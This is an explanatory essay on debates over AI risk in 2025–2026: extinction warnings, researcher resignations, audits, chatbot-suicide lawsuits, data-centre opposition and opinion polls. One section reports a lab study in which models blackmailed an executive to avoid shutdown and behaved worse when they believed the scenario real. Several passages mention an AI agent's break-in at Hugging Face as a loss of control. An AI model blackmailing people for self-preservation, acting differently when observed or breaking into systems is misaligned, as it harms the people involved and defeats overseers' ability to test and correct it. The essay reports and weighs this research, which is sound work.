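The bluntness is deliberate. Soares had argued a few months earlier that people who sound embarrassed about their fears teach their listeners to dismiss them. But readers who doubt one step may reject the whole argument. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also worries about AI catastrophe, objected that developers can examine and retrain a system many times, which evolution could not do with humans, and that the argument relied too much on a sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on weak systems may not predict how a system will behave once it is strong enough to kill everyone, and that humanity would have no second attempt. Their reply is a good reason to distrust reassuring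 tests, but it does not establish the title's claim that the first attempt would fail.

Others object to the tone of such warnings in general. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the same essay, he said the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* recounts that after someone allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that anti-AI rhetoric predictably incites violence. Yudkowsky and Soares reject attacks by individuals and want only governments to use force, but a reader who believes a company is about to kill everyone on Earth might not observe that distinction.

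### A demand for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

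The coalition could be that wide because the institute gave several reasons for a ban. The introduction mentioned people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedom and dignity, as well as extinction, so a person could sign without believing that AI would kill anyone. The demand for a ban drove other people away. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 sentence, which contained no specific demands, but none signed this one.

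The statement set no threshold for superintelligence and included no means of enforcement. Its first condition may also be circular, since scientists might need to do some of the banned research before they could agree that a superintelligence is safe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, replied that the proposal was not really a ban but a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could cause extinction. That describes the principle fairly, but a legislator would still have to decide which systems it covers.

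### Misbehaviour in the laboratory

These warnings are all about machines that do not exist yet, but laboratory demonstrations are meant to show that existing systems already behave in some of the feared ways. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an e-mail account at an invented firm. In one test, the model read e-mails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

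The researchers had designed the test so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being shut down, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. A high rate in a contrived test is very weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it to 1970s studies in which scientists convinced themselves that apes had learned human language. They argued that both fields relied too much on anecdotes, lacked proper controls and described behaviour in terms of human motives.

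The models may have been only role-playing in an obviously invented scenario. The Anthropic team tested this by asking Claude to state whether it thought the situation was real. Claude resorted to blackmail in 55% of the trials in which it said the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. This is some evidence against role-playing, although Claude could have been role-playing when it said the situation was real. The result also raises the possibility that models behave better in tests than they otherwise would. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 has since weakened the objection that such behaviour appears only when researchers script it, because nobody at OpenAI had scripted the break-in.

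### September 2026

An employee who resigns in protest can claim to have seen what outsiders have not. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but raced anyway because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

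When an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with earlier departures. Jan Leike, a far more senior researcher, got 6.1 million views in 2024 for a very similar post about leaving OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma got about a million in two days when he left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

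Coxon's argument was not new, so the difference was probably in the audience. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, credits news coverage of the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, people's own experience with AI agents, and the two companies' plans to go public. Lichtenberg adds the growing opposition to data centres, which many Americans blamed for rising electricity bills. If he is right, anger about a social harm helped spread a warning about extinction.

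Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

Evan Hubinger's reply was at least as striking as the resignation, because he leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him admitting that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that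 Hubinger also stressed that current models posed little risk. He feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. Without that qualification, his estimate sounds as if it applies to the chatbots people use today.

Coxon's sincerity is easier to defend than his forecast. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), although he still held equity in OpenAI. Lambert believes Coxon acted in good faith but notes that he had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. But Coxon revealed no hidden accident. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead to this later. His testimony is therefore mainly evidence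 of what people inside the companies believe.

Lambert doubts that these beliefs are a good guide. People at the leading companies work with "a religious energy", he writes, and having been right about past progress does not make them right about what comes next. He expects human bottlenecks and AI's uneven abilities to slow any self-improvement. Employees who think the risk is small also have no reason to resign in public, so public resignations overrepresent those who think it is large. One reader replied to Lambert that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a serious loss of control without any self-improvement, though this falls far short of showing a 10% chance of extinction.

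Others soon added their own warnings. On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could "kill us all" and that time might be running out. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) noted that he had left in July, so his departure was not a response to Coxon's. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that Josh Engels, who also left DeepMind, said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

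David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. He criticised OpenAI's management for releasing products first, then looking for problems and fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. A reader can accept this argument without any view on extinction, and it resembles the social-harms account of the Hugging Face incident, which also blamed the company's conduct.

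The companies did not deny the danger. Anthropic said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI favoured a coordinated slowdown and would not go public in 2026. Amodei then called for the leading companies in democratic countries to slow down or pause together, which he said might require an exemption from competition law. He also promised to let independent evaluators work permanently in Anthropic's offices. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) observed in *AISN #81*, the CAIS newsletter, that these calls drew more public attention to the risk. But the slowdown depended on rivals agreeing to it, and OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

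On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public and raised more than $81 billion, CAIS led an expert statement about the risks the company was taking. The MisAnthropic Statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. An earlier CAIS statement, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed in 2023, was a single sentence that blamed nobody.

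## How do people who stress social harms make their case?

People who stress social harms rely on audits, lawsuits, electricity bills and workers' testimony. They can usually show that someone suffered, but they have more difficulty showing how often this happens or that AI was the cause.

### An audit with numbers

In an algorithmic audit, researchers run a company's software on cases they choose and compare its error rates for different groups. They don't need to see the code. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female.

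People with lighter skin made up about 80% of one standard test collection and 86% of another, so a program could do badly on dark faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. The programs guessed correctly for 88% to 94% of them, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the collection, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

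| Wrong guesses | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% |

MIT News reported that two of the programs had error rates of about 47% for women with the darkest skin, hardly better than random guessing.

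Some African parliaments published worse photographs, which could have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were as sharp as the European ones, and found the same pattern. They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because dark skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

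An audit turns a complaint about prejudice into a number that a company can check and improve. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4.1% and IBM's to 17%. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 31%. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. The audits contributed to these decisions, but the companies made them during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were not the only cause.

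Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police do. This was a fair criticism, and Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves asked for research on other tasks. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested matching programs and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, although the differences were much smaller for the best programs.

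A different weakness of citing unequal error rates is that a company can fix them without changing what the product is for. Face recognition that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for mass surveillance, so many critics now ask for bans on some uses rather than more accurate software.

### Named victims

People who stress social harms tell the stories of individual victims, which are easier to remember than error rates. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users converse with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually manipulative relationship. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the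 chatbot's output. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that neither side disclosed the terms and that the companies admitted no liability in the filings. The defendants also settled four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

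Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

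No jury has heard the Raines' case yet. In February 2026 a judge coordinated it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The main legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, even if OpenAI was not careless.

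Campaigners want such suits to do more than compensate families. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes litigation as a way to regulate technology, because a precedent against OpenAI could apply to every AI product. Settlements work against this aim. Garcia's case settled before a jury could decide who was responsible, so other courts have no verdict to follow. But she and the Raines have also told their stories to the United States Senate, which can act without a verdict. Lawyers write for the public too. A Tech Justice Law (2026) press release about three new suits opens with a parent's complaint that, because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine".

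Individual cases can't show how dangerous chatbots are overall. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people, some would die by suicide whether the chatbot made things worse, helped or had no effect. The families' lawyers can reply that a court doesn't need to know the overall effect to decide whether a chatbot's design contributed to a particular death. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over the records that would settle that question.

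### Blame and existing law

These lawsuits are about decisions people made. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

The suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, show this way of assigning blame even more clearly. An 18-year-old killed eight people there in February 2026. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines and several Tumbler Ridge families, says OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged the killer's account eight months earlier. The firm alleges that safety staff then judged the threat credible and urged their leaders to tell the police, but that the leaders only closed the account. If the allegations are true, the fault lay with OpenAI's managers rather than its software. The firm earns its fees from such cases, but OpenAI has acknowledged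 that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

On this view, the remedy is to enforce existing laws. In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the American consumer-protection agency, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under a state law against deceptive business practices, and blamed the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Eight more states sued on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A court can rule on that allegation without settling what intelligence is or waiting for a legislature, although some states have also passed new child-safety laws.

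The states also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Consumer law can therefore apply to some failures of control. But a lawsuit usually comes after the injury. The threat of damages may make a company more careful about harms it could afford to pay for, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

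### Local grievances

People who have no opinion about AI may still object to a data centre near their home. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a huge data-centre project after residents protested about the water and electricity it would use in a desert. In Memphis, Tennessee, campaigners accused Elon Musk's company xAI of running gas turbines without permits near a mostly Black neighbourhood, linking AI to a long local history of industrial pollution.

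This message has the advantage of involving a specific place, a visible harm and an official who can reject the project. It also appeals across party lines. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents had helped to block or delay $64 billion worth of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Slightly more Republican than Democratic local politicians had spoken against such projects.

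Some of the numbers are unreliable. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use over a thousand times as much water as the whole population of the surrounding district. The blogger Andy Masley noticed that this implied each resident used less than a glass of water a day. The comparison was about a thousand times too high because litres had been confused with cubic metres, and Hao corrected it. Google has since estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot uses about five drops of water, though this leaves out the water that power stations use.

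People who stress social harms reply that average water use matters little to a town with a shrinking aquifer, which needs to know how much water a single data center will take. They are right, but this is a local argument and doesn't support a general claim that chatbots are draining the world's water.

Electricity is a stronger complaint in some regions. The official monitor of the largest American power market blamed data centres for $9.3 billion of extra costs in one annual auction. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand tended to lower average prices in American states between 2019 and 2024, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid.

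People who put present harms first don't agree about the environment either. In a 2023 essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called AI's carbon emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole. Data center construction has grown enormously since then, and critics now speak of environmental devastation.

A developer can also address the complaint without changing anything about AI. After the vote in Tucson, the company behind the project switched to a design that needs far less water and went ahead outside the city limits.

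### Work

Stories about work usually include an employer, so readers can easily tell who is responsible. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The following year its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that this is the usual danger. They expect AI to do most jobs badly, but think managers will still use it to dismiss some workers and make the remaining jobs worse.

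Other stories are about the people whose labour goes into AI. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading and labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT, so making the product safer for its users exposed the workers to that material.

Artists and writers complain that AI companies took their work without permission and now compete with them. They have won more than most groups. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and got a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. Authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic over copyrighted books.

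Layoffs are the weakest part of the argument that AI harms workers. An executive cutting jobs would rather attribute the cuts to AI than admit to falling sales or to having hired too many people, so a campaigner who repeats the announcement may be repeating an excuse. Data on total employment haven't helped the campaigners either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no overall effect. They can answer that a stable total doesn't help an illustrator who has lost her clients, and doesn't measure what data workers earn.

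### Corporate power

Hao's book joins these complaints into one story by comparing AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and resources, exploited labour and said they were bringing civilisation. In her account, the companies take data, water and cheap labour, and justify it by promising AI that benefits all humanity. She interviewed about 260 people, many of them current or former OpenAI employees.

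The AI Now Institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argues that if the harms have a common cause, fixing them one at a time will not be enough. It says the important question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. It recommends that campaigners organise around things people already care about, such as jobs and electricity bills.

The comparison with empire leaves out that hundreds of millions of people choose to use ChatGPT, and Hao acknowledges that AI companies do not use the violence that empires did. Her defenders can say that people who live near a data centre, and artists whose work is in the training data, had no such choice. Still, explaining every harm by corporate power can miss other causes, since breaking up OpenAI, for example, would not stop a police force from using a biased program.

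### The campaign over words

Some critics also want to change how people talk about AI, beginning with the term "AI". In 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University announced that its staff would stop using "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They would describe the specific technology instead, and name the companies that make it and the people who decide to use it.

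Bender and Hanna consider "AI" a marketing term. It covers translation software, face recognition and chatbots, which have little in common, so a success in one can make the others seem more credible than they are. They prefer "automation" because it leads people to ask what someone wants to automate and who would gain from it. They call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", partly to make them sound ridiculous.

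They object even more to words such as "understands", "thinks" and "hallucinates". These words may lead readers to trust a program as they would trust a person. They can also hide who is responsible. For example, "An algorithm denied her claim" leaves out the insurer that used the software to deny it.

There is little evidence that human-like wording increases trust. In 2024, Nanna Inie, Bender and two colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictional products, some with human-like wording and some without. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust a product. The experiment did not measure whether the wording changed whom people would blame if something went wrong, which may be the more important effect.

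The lawyers in the ChatGPT cases make a related complaint when they list the product's "anthropomorphic mannerisms" among its alleged design defects, since a lonely user might mistake simulated empathy for real empathy. But the Raines' description of ChatGPT as a "suicide coach" also compares it to a person, and it conveys their allegation far more quickly than a phrase about extruded text would.

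Words that usually describe people can also be the most useful ones for describing AI. A security team defending a network against AI agents needs to know what the agents are trying to get, and "They are trying to steal the answers" helps the team understand that, even if nobody thinks the agents have feelings. A writer can use such a sentence and still name the company that released the agents.

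### Do these critics underrate AI?

The most serious objection to the vocabulary campaign is that its plain words are misleading too. Few people who had learned to think of a chatbot as a text-extruding machine would have expected systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, two months after *The AI Con* appeared. Few would have expected the Hugging Face break-in a year later either.

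Bender has made this kind of mistake before. In 2020 she and the linguist Alexander Koller reported that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. That same year, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which was trained only on text and could add two-digit numbers.

Her main claim was about meaning, and this failure doesn't refute it, because a program might produce correct answers without understanding them as a person does. But the more levels of performance the claim is compatible with, the less the public can learn from it about what AI can do, and people need to know what AI can do to judge either social harms or catastrophic ones.

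Some critics have not changed their tone. In November 2026 Timnit Gebru, who also questions the companies' motives, told the podcast host Gil Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist" (Duran, 2026, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*). She is right, but most people who warn of superintelligence say that companies might build it, not that they already have.

Others make arguments that don't depend on AI being weak. Richards and colleagues called the models of 2023 "very impressive" and still put surveillance and manipulation ahead of extinction. AI Now's question about OpenAI's power matters just as much if ChatGPT works well. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now did not need to deny that OpenAI's models could hack when she blamed the company's irresponsibility for the break-in, and neither did the states that sued. If anything, greater ability strengthens their case, because a company that tests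 a capable system carelessly can do more damage.

Critics most need to decide how capable they think AI is when they forecast job losses. They can consistently say that AI does a job badly and that managers will use it to replace people anyway. Klarna's experience partly fits this, though the company also started hiring again. Companies that replace good workers with bad software tend to lose customers, which limits how many jobs can disappear this way. A critic who predicts permanent mass unemployment therefore has to accept that AI will be good at the work.

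## What does the public worry about?

Most Americans say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival, but they put the cost of living far ahead of AI when pollsters ask about the country's problems. Both answers can be sincere because the questions measure different things. Pollsters can ask whether a danger worries people, how likely they think it is, whether it worries them more than other dangers of AI, or how AI ranks among all public problems, which is its salience. Someone arguing that the public does or doesn't care about extinction can usually find a poll that seems to prove it.

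### Worry about human survival

The best-known figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of the 1,202 American adults interviewed were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac conducted the interviews about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and released the results on 30 September.

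The phrase "could potentially" covers even very unlikely outcomes. A person who thinks extinction is very improbable can still be somewhat concerned about it, just as a passenger can worry about a plane crash without expecting one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. This reading is fair if "a risk" can include a tiny one.

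The answers may also reflect a general feeling about AI. Six months earlier, in March, Quinnipiac University Poll's similarly titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were about AI, without mentioning survival. Then too, 38% were very concerned and 42% were somewhat concerned. Mentioning the end of humanity made surprisingly little difference, although the comparison is rough because so much happened between the two polls.

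Other pollsters found similar worries that month. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Americans were optimistic about what AI could do for science, but pessimistic overall.

### How likely people think it is

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a September Politico poll that asked more than 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance, including 17% who were almost certain. Another 22% thought the chance was very small or zero. Only 26% thought that AI leaders were warning about this danger as a marketing stunt.

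Nobody knows what number the respondents had in mind. The typical researcher's 5% in the AI Impacts survey might seem moderate to one person and very small to another, so the Politico result can't show whether the public is more or less worried than the experts.

It conflicts with an earlier account of public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that a growing number of surveys showed the public thought catastrophic AI risks were unlikely. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI. People may have changed their minds after the Hugging Face break-in and the resignations, or they may have been answering a different question. The worry is older than 2026. In a 2023 Quinnipiac poll, reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten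 humanity and 31% thought it would help.

### Ranking the dangers of AI

In a September Quinnipiac University poll, respondents were asked which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

This result shows that Americans fear what other people might do with AI more than they fear AI acting alone. It doesn't show support for the social-harms framing, because the question didn't mention discrimination, lost jobs or children, and people who use the technical-safety framing warn about misuse too. A respondent who pictured a terrorist designing a virus with AI, for example, would have been among the 52%.

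A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, comes closer to comparing the two framings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm. However, respondents rated each goal separately, so the results don't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

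Job losses worry people more as a national problem than as a personal one. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. But only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar share in a Gallup poll, 27%, up seven points in a year.

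Voters sometimes complain more about AI's effect on privacy than about its effect on jobs. In April, 63% of voters told Fox News that AI hurt privacy, while 13% said it helped. On American job creation, 56% said it hurt and 21% said it helped (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

Chapman University surveys Americans about fears of all kinds, including fears about AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third in this year's survey, after corrupt government officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. These were the first AI fears to reach the top ten. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, before the Hugging Face break-in. The fear of AI replacing humans at work ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

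### Ranking AI among all public problems

Chapman asked what people fear, which is different from what they want politicians to deal with. Corrupt officials top Chapman's list of fears every year, but inflation has been Americans' most important issue for four years, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). The share of Americans who chose it as their top issue reached a new high in late October.

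Other polls before the 3 November midterm elections had similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Coxon's warning had reached a very large audience less than two months before.

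AI also ranks low among public concerns outside the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Seismic's staff have an interest in the low ranking because they use it to argue for a change of message, but AI also ranked low in the American polls of 2026.

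A low rank can still understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill will probably tell a pollster that the problem is the cost of living, and someone who expects a chatbot to take her job may say it is unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people's worries about AI are linked to their other grievances.

This helps to explain how AI could matter in the midterms while ranking so far down the list. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story on the September Quinnipiac poll, calls AI a key election issue because of data centres and fears about jobs, and says many candidates in both parties were running against AI expansion. In the poll, 72% of Americans said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons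 in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise, so a candidate can win their votes without mentioning AI's abilities.

### What people want done

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September, 91% of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, was favoured by 86% and opposed by 9%. Most respondents also distrusted the people running these companies, with 74% having little or no trust in them.

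The words "even if it slows down AI development" add little weight to the 86%, because most respondents would not have seen a slowdown as a drawback. When Quinnipiac also gave them four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or did not answer. A question about standards that raised prices or delayed a new medicine would be a harder test of support.

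Support for a complete stop depends heavily on what other answers a poll offers. In the Politico poll, Landymore reports, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause, well above Quinnipiac's 30%. This is probably partly because Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, which many people prefer. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

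In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% also agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that this leaves it unclear whether they would put competition or safety first. Nine months earlier, Fox News had made voters choose between similar options. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording favored the careful approach, though, because few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose being careful.

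### How the question changes the answer

Roser compared five American surveys for the website Our World in Data to see how much such details matter. Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac's interviewers ask whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives and offer no middle answer. In March, 55% said harm and 34% said good.

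The negative shares are almost equal, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. Many people who would choose "equally" may lean towards "good" when "equally" isn't an option. The questions also measure different things, because a person can be nervous about AI and still expect to benefit from it. A campaigner who quotes only Pew's 9% makes AI look more unpopular than it is, and a company that quotes only Quinnipiac's 34% hides how few people are enthusiastic.

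All five surveys in Roser's comparison had more negative than positive answers, but a question that mentions science can get the opposite result. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. But about 70% of the same respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% expected valuable ones.

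Some survey questions combine several claims. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether AI was the latest in a long line of technologies that people would learn to use to improve their lives, or was very different from earlier technologies and threatened to harm humans and society. Each answer got 49%. Someone who thought AI was unprecedented but good, or ordinary but harmful, had no suitable answer.

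Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser included only probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random, for example by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As an example of how these can mislead, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% agreed.

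Many polls about AI use opt-in panels. YouGov (2026) selects respondents for its polls with The Economist from such a panel and tries to make them representative of the country. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% of respondents in one of these polls thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC, which uses a probability sample, found 64% in September. The gap could come from differences in the samples, the answer options or the month, but both polls show a clear majority.

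### Did September change people's minds?

Quinnipiac asked the same two questions in March and September 2026, before and after the resignations, so comparing the answers is the cleanest way to see whether public opinion changed. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives went from 55% to 53%, while the share who thought it would do more good stayed at 34%. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% to 72%. With samples of this size, chance can easily produce a two-point difference but would rarely produce a seven-point one.

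So expectations of harm in daily life did not measurably rise over a period that included the Hugging Face break-in and the most widely read extinction warning ever posted. They had risen much more in the previous year, from 44% in April 2025. Electricity bills are an obvious alternative explanation for the increase in opposition to data centres.

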